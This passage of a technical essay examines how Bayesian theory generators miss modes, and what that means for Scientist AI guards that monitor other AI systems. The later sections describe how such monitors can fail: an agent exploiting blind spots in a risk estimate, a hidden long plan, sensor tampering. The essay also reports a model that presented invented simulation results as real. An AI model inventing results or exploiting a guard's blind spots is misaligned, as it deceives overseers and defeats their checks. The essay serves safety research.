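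A stricter test in Deleu's thesis uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the probabilities of all the graphs. This measure averages how far each distribution is from the midpoint between the two. It is 0 when the distributions match and log 2, or about 0.69, when they do not overlap. For the five-variable result, the last column of the table gives the share of the posterior that a generator would have to miss to get the same divergence if it were exact on the rest.

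| Training method | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables | Equivalent missed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring graphs, off-policy | 0.000005 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 | 0.1% |
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 | 0.2% |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 | 60% |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 | 65% |
| Reverse KL, off-policy | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 | 99% |

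The two on-policy methods do about equally badly, as expected, since they provably follow the same average gradient. The last row reflects the importance weights that the reverse KL needs when training is off-policy. The divergence does not distinguish graphs that a generator never produces from graphs that it produces in the wrong proportion, so the on-policy generators may have reached every graph but in poor proportions.

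These are the clearest results on real theory spaces, and they show that off-policy training can recover nearly all of a posterior that on-policy training gets badly wrong. But random steps can reach most of the good graphs when there are only 29,281 in total, whereas the same amount of random exploration covers a negligible fraction of the 10^72 graphs on 20 variables.

### Graphs together with their parameters

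DAG-GFlowNet needs a formula for the average over parameters, which exists for only a few kinds of model. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) introduced a successor, JSP-GFN, that also samples the parameters. When the generator stops adding arrows, it draws a value for each parameter, and the score uses the likelihood of the data under those values. A small neural network can then model each dependence instead of a straight line.

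Deleu tested JSP-GFN on 20 linear problems with five variables, where the exact posterior is available. The table compares JSP-GFN's arrow probabilities with the exact ones.

| Method | Typical error in arrow probabilities | Correlation with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| JSP-GFN | 0.018 | 0.998 |
| BCD Nets (variational) | 0.215 | 0.819 |
| DiBS (variational) | 0.312 | 0.737 |
| Search on resampled data (GES) | 0.263 | 0.635 |
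| MCMC, graph and parameters proposed together | 0.357 | 0.067 |
| MCMC, graph and parameters proposed in turn | 0.357 | 0.028 |

The variational methods fit a simpler family of distributions to the posterior. The MCMC results are surprisingly poor for a problem with so few graphs. Both chains had to move through graphs and parameter values together, which is much harder than moving through graphs alone because adding an arrow with badly chosen parameters lowers the score. The comparison is therefore better evidence about these two chains than about MCMC in general.

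JSP-GFN's parameter values were also far more probable under the exact posterior than those of any other method. That measure averages over each method's own samples, so it cannot by itself show whether a method missed a region. In this test, the exact posterior over the parameters is a single bell-shaped distribution for each graph, so there was no separate region to miss.

### When nobody can list the graphs

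Deleu and colleagues generated data from known random graphs with 20 variables and about 40 arrows. They measured how many arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to turn each sampled graph into the true one. DAG-GFlowNet was competitive with two MCMC methods, two variational methods and two methods based on resampling the data. With 50 variables it was still competitive, but its results varied more, partly because the network underfitted the data.

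Distance to the true graph is a poor test for missed theories, as Deleu points out. A generator that returned only the true graph would have a distance of zero, although it would miss every equivalent graph. The measure also favours graphs with few arrows. A graph with no arrows would have a distance of about 40, the number of arrows it lacks. And with only 100 observations, the true graph need not be among the most probable ones.

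Another test samples 1,000 graphs from the generator and plots the log-probability it gives each graph against the graph's log-score. For a perfect generator, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1, because its probabilities are the scores divided by Z. The slopes for DAG-GFlowNet and JSP-GFN on 20 variables were close to 1, which Deleu takes as evidence of accuracy "at least around the modes it captures". A generator that samples only part of the posterior, but in the correct proportions, also gives a slope of 1, because it overstates every probability there by the same factor. This raises the line, but checking the line's height requires Z.

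Even the slope gets harder to measure as graphs grow, because the generator's probability for a graph with 40 arrows is a sum over about 8 × 10^47 construction paths. Deleu estimates this sum by searching for the most probable paths and sampling from the rest, but the estimate is reliable only up to a certain number of arrows.

Deleu's third test measures how well the sampled theories predict new data. On 20 variables, JSP-GFN predicted best when the true model was linear. When the true model was built from neural networks, JSP-GFN performed about as well as DiBS and was competitive with the better MCMC method. This test works at any size, but it only ranks methods against each other. If two equivalent graphs make the same predictions about passive data, a generator can drop one without predicting any worse. Deleu regards reliable evaluation at this scale as an open problem.

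Dynamic programming can give exact answers without listing every graph. It builds them up from subsets of the variables, which is possible because the log-score is a sum of one term per variable. According to Deleu, the fastest such method for drawing exact samples from the posterior needs computation that grows as 2.829^d for d variables. For 20 variables that is about 10^9, ignoring smaller factors, compared with 10^72 graphs. Exact samples may therefore be obtainable for linear problems of this size, and the forward KL estimated from them would directly reveal missed graphs. For 61 variables, however, the same formula gives about 10^27. The method also doesn't work when the model has no formula for the average over parameters, which is the case JSP-GFN was designed for.

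### Coverage on protein data

Deleu and colleagues also used measurements of 11 proteins in 853 human immune cells. The true posterior is unknown, but biologists have drawn a consensus graph with 17 arrows. In the table, distance is the average number of changes needed to turn a sampled graph into the consensus graph. AUROC is the chance that a method gives a consensus arrow a higher probability than an absent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column describes 1,000 sampled graphs.

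| Method | Average arrows | Distance | AUROC | Variety in the samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure MCMC | 10.96 | 22.66 | 0.508 | Many classes, several graphs in some |
| BCD Nets | 4.14 | 18.14 | 0.510 | Two graphs in total |
| DiBS | 12.62 | 23.32 | 0.518 | Many classes, rarely more than one graph in each |
| DAG-GFlowNet | 11.25 | 22.88 | 0.541 | Many classes, several graphs in some |

BCD Nets has the best distance but has collapsed onto two graphs. A graph with no arrows would have an even better distance, 17. The two graphs also score poorly. In the thesis, Deleu puts their log-score near −10,850, while a classical search found a class of graphs at −10,716. With equal priors, each graph in that class is more than 10^56 times as probable as either of the two.

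DiBS fails in other ways. Some of its graphs have log-scores as low as about −12,600, and it rarely returns more than one member of a class, although all members are equally probable. About 1.5% of its graphs contain a loop and so are not valid theories.

DAG-GFlowNet passed both checks, since it found several classes and several graphs within some of them. However, structure MCMC found a class that scored higher than any in DAG-GFlowNet's 1,000 samples. This one missing class does not show how much probability the generator missed.

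A second experiment added data from interventions on the proteins, for 5,400 measurements in all. Dynamic programming gives the exact probability of each arrow, and these probabilities have an AUROC of 0.816 against the consensus graph. DAG-GFlowNet had an AUROC of 0.700 and structure MCMC had 0.665. Both methods therefore differ noticeably from the exact posterior on a problem with only 11 variables, but we can't tell from these scores which graphs account for the difference.

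More data can make the generator's task harder. JSP-GFN's slope was close to 1 with 100 of the protein measurements, but with 4,200 it fell to 0.78 and the samples clustered around a few graphs. At that slope, the generator makes a theory whose log-score is 10 units above another's only about 2,500 times as probable, when it should be about 22,000 times. Deleu explains that a larger dataset makes the posterior more sharply peaked, so adding one arrow can change the score by a large amount, and the network has to reproduce these jumps.

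On the protein data, JSP-GFN's predictions on unseen interventions were slightly worse than those of the better of two MCMC methods. But on measurements of 61 genes, its prediction error, measured as negative log-likelihood, was about a quarter of that method's. All of these experiments were far smaller than the human genome, which has roughly 20,000 genes. Deleu considers efficient exploration the main open problem for GFlowNets and expects that occasional random steps will not be enough to find all the modes.

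### Language models as generators of theories

A language model gives a probability to any text, so it can act both as a prior over theories written in words and as a generator of them. In 2024 Hu, Jain and co-workers, in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, used GFlowNet losses to fine-tune a model towards a posterior of this kind. The sampled object could be, for example, the reasoning that links a question to a known answer. Its score is the original model's probability of writing that reasoning, multiplied by the probability of the answer given the reasoning. These are a prior and a likelihood. A text written from left to right has only one construction path, so trajectory balance becomes:

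Z × P_trained(text) = P_original(text) × P(data | text)

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to improve a language model after its initial training, can have a target of the same form. It typically maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model, original model)

The penalty keeps the trained model close to the original, and β sets its strength. The best possible model is then

P*(text) = P_original(text) × exp(reward / β) / Z

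Substituting P* into the objective gives β × log Z − β × KL(trained model, P*). The first term is constant, so maximising the objective means minimising the reverse KL divergence, from the trained model to P*. If the reward is the log-likelihood of the data and β is 1, P* is the posterior. Because the divergence is the reverse KL, on-policy training can miss modes here, as it can in a GFlowNet.

The target can strongly favour an answer that on-policy training is unlikely to find. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with β = 0.1. The target multiplies the weight of correct answers by e^10, or about 22,000. If the only correct answer has an original probability of one in a thousand, its target probability is 96%. If it starts at one in a million, its target probability is about 2%, or 99.8% with β = 0.05. Even then, on-policy training needs about a million attempts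 to find it once.

Suppose two answers are correct, and their original probabilities are one in a hundred and one in a million. Both get the same reward, so the first remains 10,000 times as probable as the second under the target for any β. If the original probabilities are a reasonable prior, this is correct Bayesian behaviour and the rare answer is implausible. But a language model may rarely write a theory because it is unfamiliar or awkward to express. The target then has the same bias, and even perfect training would leave the theory rare.

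### Reaching answers that the original model almost never gives

To test whether reinforcement learning extends the range of problems a model can solve, researchers sample many answers to each problem and count it as solved if any answer is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Training can raise the success rate on a single attempt but lower it over many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another once in a hundred attempts, and training changes these rates to 99% and one in ten thousand. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from about 26% to 50%, but the average chance of success within 256 attempts falls from 96% to 51%, because the trained model rarely solves the second problem.

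In 2025 Yue, Chen and co-workers reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained on problems with checkable answers did better than their base models when given few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up or overtook them when given many. Most of the trained models' successful reasoning was of a kind the base models already produced. Training on a stronger model's outputs, however, could add new kinds of reasoning, much as training on off-policy paths can help a GFlowNet find a theory it would not reach through its own sampling.

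*ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and co-workers in the same year, gives contrary evidence. They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed to solve in any number of attempts. Their method periodically replaces the original model in the KL penalty with the current one. If each stage reached its target, two stages would multiply the weight of a correct answer by exp(2 × reward / β), so repeated stages can move the model much further from its starting point than one stage can.

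The two results are compatible. Failing a finite number of times doesn't prove that the original model gives an answer zero probability, and skills learned on easier tasks can make a previously rare chain of steps more likely. Both studies count a problem as solved if the model finds one good answer, so a model could solve every problem while always returning the same one of several equivalent theories. Sampling from a posterior over theories requires returning all the good answers in the right proportions.

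### Weighing hypotheses and thinking of them

An agent that reasons about theories has to think of candidate theories and then divide probability among them. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested language models in two settings that differ in who supplies the candidates.

Each fictional world in ProteinWorld has eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The researchers give the model the prior and all the other probabilities it needs. After each experiment, the model states a probability for each class, and the researchers compare these probabilities with the exact posterior using the forward KL. They raise any stated probability below one in a million to one in a million. A model that wrongly ruled out a class with 40% of the posterior, but gave the others the right relative probabilities, would therefore have a divergence of 4.85, the same as the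 generator that produces B once in a million samples.

When the models answered without reasoning first, the probability they gave to the true class ended at least 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian agent. With reasoning, the newer models' divergence fell almost to zero, and one of them matched the Bayesian agent throughout. In a harder version, where the likelihood had no formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro's response correctly stated that a simulation was needed but reported invented results. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian agent.

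In the other setting, Twenty Questions, the model has to identify an animal and think of the candidates itself. It keeps a list of animals, which it trims and extends after every question. Reasoning helped here too, and the best model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

That consistency does not measure whether the list was complete. Filbry and colleagues build the reference posterior from the model's own list and its own judgements of how well each animal fits the answers, so an animal missing from the list is missing from both distributions and adds nothing to the divergence. The probability on the true animal falls to zero when the model has not listed it, but it also falls when the model weighs its candidates badly or asks poor questions. The study therefore gives good evidence that current models with reasoning and code can weigh a complete list, but much less evidence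 about whether they can produce one.

Filbry and colleagues asked language models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film's rating passing various thresholds. When they asked in separate conversations, most models' answers violated basic rules of probability in more than half of the 30 scenarios. Within one conversation, the violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single scenario for Gemma 4. If a system asks a language model to score theories one at a time in separate conversations, the scores may therefore not be comparable, even if each looks sensible by itself.

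### A system that adds theories when its predictions fail

Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, gives the two tasks to different parts of one system. A language model proposes theories, and ordinary Bayesian calculation weighs them. The theories are equations or simulations of a process, such as a chemical reaction or the firing of a nerve cell. The system repeats these steps:

1. It fits every theory in its current pool and calculates each one's likelihood, averaged over its parameters or approximated.
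2. It applies Bayes' rule to the pool and keeps the highest-scoring theories.
3. It chooses the experiment on which the theories in the pool disagree most, and runs it.
4. It checks how well the best theory predicts the results. If the error is too large, it shows the language model the data and, where available, the current theories and their errors, and asks for new theories or changes to old ones.

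The check in the last step supplies information that a GFlowNet lacks, because it can show that all the system's theories predict badly, which suggests that something is missing. But if A explains the data as well as B does, the check passes and doesn't prompt a search for B. The choice of experiment doesn't solve this problem, because the system selects experiments on which theories already in the pool disagree. If B is absent and the other theories agree with A, an experiment that would separate A from B appears uninformative.

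In one of Murphy's tests, the system has to find the rate formula for each of 57 simulated chemical reactions. An error of up to 0.05 counts as a pass, and Murphy gives three examples of formulas found after 15 experiments. For a standard enzyme reaction, the system found the true formula, with an error of 0.002. For a more complex one, it found the true formula multiplied by unnecessary factors, with an error of 0.033. In the third reaction, the rate grew as a power of the concentration, but the system chose a formula that levels off at high concentrations. Its error was 0.115, while a competing system that fitted a power law had an error of 0.018. The levelling-off formula behaves like a power law when its saturation constant is large, so the proposed theory included a close approximation to the true formula, but the fit did not find it.

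These tests measure predictions on new experiments, not coverage of the posterior. Murphy chose this measure because different mechanisms can make similar predictions. For the same reason, the tests do not show how many good alternatives were missing from the pool. The probabilities also depend on which theories the language model proposes. By default, every theory in the pool has the same prior. If A and B explain the data equally well but the pool contains nine slight variants of A and one version of B, the A family gets 90% of the probability.

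The system also discards theories to save computation, and Murphy warns that this can lose a theory that would have become useful later. Suppose early data make theory B a thousand times less probable than theory A, and the system drops B. Ten later observations that each favour B by a factor of two would make B about as probable as A, but the system can't compare them unless the language model proposes B again.

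## What a missed theory does to predictions

A theory that a system has dropped or never found matters in practice only if it would have changed a prediction. In Bayesian inference, each theory gives its own probability for an event, and the prediction is the average of these, weighted by how probable each theory is. This average is the *posterior predictive*:

P(event | data) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(event | theory)

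The sum usually has too many terms to compute, so a program can instead draw theories from a generator and average their predictions. The average leaves out any theory that the generator never produces.

### The size of the error

Suppose the missing theories hold a share M of the posterior, and the generator produces all the others in the right proportions. Let "kept" be the average prediction of the theories it produces and "missed" the average prediction of those it does not. Then

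correct probability = (1 − M) × kept + M × missed

reported probability = kept

reported − correct = M × (kept − missed)

Both averages lie between 0 and 1, so the error is at most M. The table applies this to theory B, which has a posterior probability of 0.4.

| Chance of harm according to B | According to the other theories | Correct probability | Reported without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
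| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

In the first row, only B predicts harm, so the generator that missed B reports no risk. In the third row, B agrees with the other theories, so leaving it out has no effect. The last row shows that missing a theory can also make a system too cautious.

Missing a theory can be harmless for one question and serious for another. A generator with only one of the two barometer theories still predicts passive readings correctly. But if each theory has half of the posterior, the correct probability that moving the needle by hand will change the weather is 0.5, and this generator gives 0 or 1. Questions about whether an action is safe are similar, because they are also about what would happen if someone intervened.

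Similarly, if the generator produces B too rarely but has the right proportions within each mode, the error is at most the missing mass. For example, if B makes up one sample in a hundred, the reported chance of harm is 0.01 instead of 0.4, and the error of 0.39 equals the missing mass.

Even a small M can cause serious errors, for two reasons. First, an error of 0.01 hardly matters for a coin flip, but it can turn a 1% risk of disaster into a reported risk of zero. Second, the missed share can grow when a question includes new evidence. Suppose B has 1% of the posterior, but the question describes a situation that B makes 100 times as probable as the other theories do. Given that situation, B's probability rises to about 50%, and leaving it out can cause an error as large as 0.5.

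### What averaging is meant to prevent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al.) recommends averaging over theories to protect against overconfidence. Ordinary training allows a network to put all its probability on one explanation of the data even when another fits just as well, because doing so doesn't worsen its score on the training objective. If only one of two equally good explanations predicts harm, the network may arbitrarily end up with the one that doesn't. The posterior predictive would put the risk halfway between the two explanations' predictions.

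This protection works only if the generator produces both explanations. A generator that has missed B gives the same answer as a network that arbitrarily chose A, but its answer appears better supported. About 400 of 1,000 theories drawn from the true posterior would predict harm, while none of 1,000 drawn from the generator would, so a standard 95% confidence limit would put the risk below about 0.3%. Disagreement among the sampled theories, the usual sign of uncertainty, is also absent.

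### The Scientist AI proposal

A missed theory has the most serious consequences when a machine uses the prediction to decide whether to allow an action. Bengio and colleagues proposed such a use in February 2025 as part of Scientist AI, a design meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Its two main parts are a *world model*, which generates causal theories in proportion to their posterior probability, and an *inference machine*, a second neural network that answers questions by approximating the posterior predictive.

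Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because a theory can be much simpler than its consequences. The rules of Go fit on a page, but no computer can work out perfect play. Programs became superhuman at Go by training on games generated from the rules, and the inference machine would likewise train on synthetic examples generated from the world model's theories. Bengio and colleagues expect this to reduce the need for real data and to provide practice on dangerous situations that real data rarely include.

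They also propose using Scientist AI as a guard on another AI system:

1. The theory generator produces the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. The inference machine estimates the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, the guard blocks the action.

A missed theory would affect every stage. If the world model never generates B, none of the synthetic examples come from B, and the inference machine learns that the action is harmless. Adding real data would not correct this if A explains those data equally well. If the generator misses an interpretation of the safety rule, that interpretation would also be missing from the first step.

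The design could also find a theory but give it too little weight. The inference machine would help to estimate each theory's likelihood, and Bengio and colleagues expect it to underestimate the likelihood of theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. They see this as an advantage because it would lead the system to use chemistry for large molecules instead of intractable quantum equations. But if it underestimated B's likelihood by a factor of 100, B's share would fall from 40% to about 0.7%, and a guard with a 1% threshold would allow the action. A theory in which the monitored system is following a long, hidden plan could also have consequences that take a lot of computation to work out.

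Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried these inference methods only on short theories from particular domains, using networks much smaller than frontier AI systems.

### More compute and unfound theories

Two statements in the proposal seem to conflict. One is that the system's answers converge to the correct probabilities as computing power increases. The other is that ensuring the system has considered every valid theory would take more computing power than anyone could provide.

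Both statements can be true, because the first is about convergence with unlimited computation and the second is about what training can achieve with the computation available in practice. The training objective has a single best solution, the exact posterior, and a generator that has missed B has not reached it. With enough exploration and a large enough network, training would eventually find B and correct the error.

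Suppose random steps lead to B about once in a trillion training paths, as in the earlier example of a graph that needs three unlikely arrows. The chance of having found B is 0.1% after a billion paths and 99.995% after ten trillion. The reported risk stays at zero until training reaches B, then can start to approach 0.4.

Bengio and colleagues also make the stronger claim that more computing power "reliably improves accuracy", which doesn't follow from convergence. Before the generator finds B, extra training can refine its estimates for the known theories without bringing the estimated risk any closer to 0.4. If all of the extra computation goes into on-policy training, it may barely help the generator find B.

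### Known theories, confidence intervals and thresholds

The first remedy Bengio and colleagues propose is to have the system score all existing human scientific theories. This would work well if B were among them, because its score would show that it deserves as much weight as A, and averaging over the enlarged set would give the correct risk of 0.4.

The remedy is better suited to science than to guarding an AI system, because published theories mostly concern general laws. A guard would have to judge particular situations, such as what a new piece of code will do on a given network, and nobody is likely to have published the relevant explanation. A published theory may also be only one member of a mode, in which case the generator still has to learn the rest.

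Their second remedy is to put confidence intervals around the predicted probabilities and have the guard act on the cautious end. They offer this for the exploitation problem, in which the generator has found a mode but learned its shape poorly. In the earlier example, the generator gave a variant of A a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.1. Test samples would include that variant about once in fifty, so they could reveal the error. Test samples from a generator that never produces B contain no sign of B, so the interval can be narrow and wrong.

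A stricter threshold has a similar weakness. Suppose the guard must block any action whose true risk exceeds t. If the missing theories hold a share M of the posterior and might all predict harm, the guard can safely accept an action only when

reported risk ≤ (t − M) / (1 − M)

With t = 1% and M = 0.4%, the guard must block anything with a reported risk above about 0.6%. If M is 1% or more, even a reported risk of zero is too high, because the guard cannot assume that the missing theories add nothing to the true risk. Choosing a safe margin therefore requires an upper bound on M, which a search can provide only under the restrictive conditions described earlier.

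Bengio and colleagues also want the guard to reject questions whose premises are extremely improbable, mainly because clever systems might exploit contradictory instructions or numerical errors. This precaution could catch some missed theories by accident. Suppose a question describes a situation with a probability of 0.5 under B and one in a million under every other theory. A generator without B gives the situation a probability of about one in a million, so the guard rejects the question. If A instead makes the situation as probable as B does, the question passes.

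### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

A guard can also look for one plausible theory that predicts harm, instead of averaging over all theories. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee in which one unknown member holds the correct theory. A majority vote may go against that member. Acting on the most pessimistic member's estimate is always safe, but it can be far too cautious if that member's theory is implausible.

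Their main rule therefore considers only theories with enough support. List the theories from most to least probable, and keep each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. The guard then uses the highest risk predicted by any theory it has kept. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always in the kept set, however much data arrive. The highest risk in the set is then at least as high as the true risk. The proof uses the fact that data generated by the true theory seldom count heavily against it. The chance that its posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

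The result requires the true theory to have a nonzero prior probability, and the guard also requires a rough estimate of it. If the true theory takes 20 bits to write down and so has a prior of 2^-20, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 5 × 10^-8. When the leading theory has a posterior probability of 0.4, the kept set could then contain up to about 19 million theories.

This rule works better than averaging when the generator produces B too rarely. With α = 0.1, B qualifies easily because its score is half of the combined score of A and B. The calculation uses only ratios of scores, so it doesn't need Z. Even if the generator produces B only once in a million samples, that one sample is enough for the guard to keep B and block the action, whereas averaging over the samples would give a risk of about one in a million.

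The rule does not help if the generator never finds B. B's prior of 0.2 satisfies the theorem's assumption, so the guarantee holds for a guard that can examine every theory, but a guard that examines only the generator's samples would still report zero. Bengio and colleagues list efficient search for a cautious theory as an open problem, and note that approximating the kept set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

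They also prove a simpler result for independent observations, using the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted risk. After enough data, the risk predicted by that theory is at least the true risk. But they don't show how much data is enough, and the result requires every theory to make different predictions about the observations. The two barometer theories make the same predictions when all the data are passive, so the result doesn't apply to them in that case.

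The main rule does not have this condition, which matters in one of the paper's examples. Under one theory, a sensor reports harm whenever harm occurs. Under another, it reports whatever its recording system registers, which could differ from the actual harm if someone tampered with the system. While the recording system works, the two theories predict the same data, so no amount of data can separate them. With a small enough α, the guard is very likely to keep both, so it can block a first attempt at tampering. A generator that had dropped the first theory would have no basis for treating tampering as harmful.

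Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a game where an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options and the game ends in an explosion if the reward is too high. The guard rejected almost everything when α was close to 0, but when α was close to 1 it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guard that averages over theories. The game has only 1,024 possible theories, few enough to list, so the experiment tests how to use a complete posterior, not how to find the theories.

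Another open problem in the paper is that the agent proposing actions may learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate. Suppose a missed theory affects only one action in a million. Randomly chosen actions would seldom trigger the error, but an agent that keeps proposing actions until the guard accepts a dangerous one could find it.

### LawZero's 2026 design

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has since developed Scientist AI into a system in which a neutral estimator checks the output of a generator. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the estimator the Predictor and the generator the Explainer. The Predictor gives the probability that a statement is true, either directly or by averaging over possible explanations. For the second method, the Explainer proposes relevant statements whose truth is unknown, and the Predictor estimates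 how probable each is and what would follow if it were true or false.

This arrangement could make a missing explanation less damaging. Suppose the Explainer proposes only the statement "A is true", and an accurate Predictor gives it a probability of 0.4. If A is true there is no harm, and if A is false the chance of harm is 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds. The overall probability of harm is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, which is correct even though the Explainer never proposed B. A generator of complete theories cannot do this, because it has to divide all the probability among the theories it generates.

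The calculation depends on the Predictor having learned that something other than A could cause harm. During training, the Explainer also chooses which unobserved statements the Predictor trains on. If the Explainer never proposes B, the Predictor may put too much probability on A, or wrongly predict that the action is safe when A is false.

One training requirement makes such gaps less likely. Whenever the data record that someone made a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals. This extends the earlier plan to supply human theories, because it covers every claim in the dataset, not only scientific ones, but it does not cover explanations that nobody has put forward. Bengio and colleagues introduced the requirement partly to answer the objection that most training text records what people have said, so the Predictor would get little practice at judging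 what is true.

The 2026 guard compares the risk of harm if the system releases an answer with the risk if it withholds it. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55% and the chance that releasing this figure leads to harm at 30%, so the system withholds the answer. If the Predictor had missed the explanation that connects the answer to the harm, it would have estimated the two risks as equal, and the system would have released the answer.

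In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough training, the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on almost all the questions it receives. They deduce from this that confident errors become rare, but acknowledge that after any finite amount of training the Predictor may still be overconfident on some unusual questions. A guard's most important questions may be among these, because new kinds of danger are unusual by definition.

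According to the published summary of a talk by Bengio in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, people can trust such a system when it is highly confident. The same limit applies to this claim. The 2026 paper calls a Predictor honest if no preference about outcomes influences its answers, and accepts that an honest Predictor can be wrong. A Predictor that had missed B could report a risk of zero and still be honest by this definition.

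### Objections and an outside test

One objection to the 2026 paper's argument is that exact Bayesian inference is intractable, so nobody should rely on an approximation for safety. Bengio and colleagues reply that approximation errors do not give the system a motive to steer the world, and that they appear as higher loss or greater uncertainty, which a guard can handle by widening its margins or declining to answer. The first claim is reasonable, but the second does not hold for every missed theory. Computing the training objective exactly would reveal the omission of B, because only the true posterior has zero loss. An estimate from sampled questions and explanations can miss it, as the average loss of a GFlowNet does.

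Their central safety theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor whose errors combine to allow a major harm. The bound is the share of such Predictors among untrained ones with a similar loss, multiplied by a limit on how much training can increase that share. To show why the share might be tiny, they imagine a harm that requires 10,000 safety judgements to be wrong. If each were independently wrong with probability 0.01, all would be wrong with probability 10^-20000.

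Bengio and colleagues stress that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. Errors caused by a missed theory are not independent. If all 10,000 judgements depend on B, a Predictor that has missed B gets every one of them wrong, so if one training run in a hundred misses B, the probability of 10,000 errors is 0.01. Bengio and colleagues argue that such coordinated errors are rare whatever their cause, and that training has no signal that favours them. But training can miss a mode repeatedly without any such signal, because its samples seldom reach it. They leave corrections for finite computation outside the paper's scope, so they do not estimate how often this would happen.

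Since the Predictor can answer directly or by averaging over explanations, a disagreement between the two answers could reveal a mistake. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven existing language models are consistent in this way. In one problem, three news sources report on whether a factory will close, and the hidden variable is whether one of them, a gazette, is careful or careless. The correct calculation is

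0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The first number in each product is the probability that the gazette is careful or careless, and the second is the probability of closure in that case. Potash asked each model for all of these probabilities in separate conversations, then compared its direct answer with the average implied by its other answers.

The two differed by less than two percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Potash concludes that a system that averages such a model's judgements would inherit errors that further sampling cannot remove. None of the models had LawZero's proposed training, which penalises inconsistency, so the results show why that training may be needed but do not test whether it works.

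Comparing a model's two answers helped find mistakes. When the answers differed widely, the direct answer was on average two to five times as far from the truth as when they nearly matched. But averaging the two did not reliably correct the mistakes, since for every model the average was closer to the truth than the direct answer in fewer than half of the cases.

Potash supplied the possible values of the hidden variable, so the models did not have to generate them. In LawZero's design, the Explainer would have to propose the explanations. If it missed B but the Predictor's direct answer still reflected B, the two estimates of risk could be 0 and 0.4, and the gap would expose the problem. If the Predictor also missed B, both estimates would be 0 and the check would find no disagreement.
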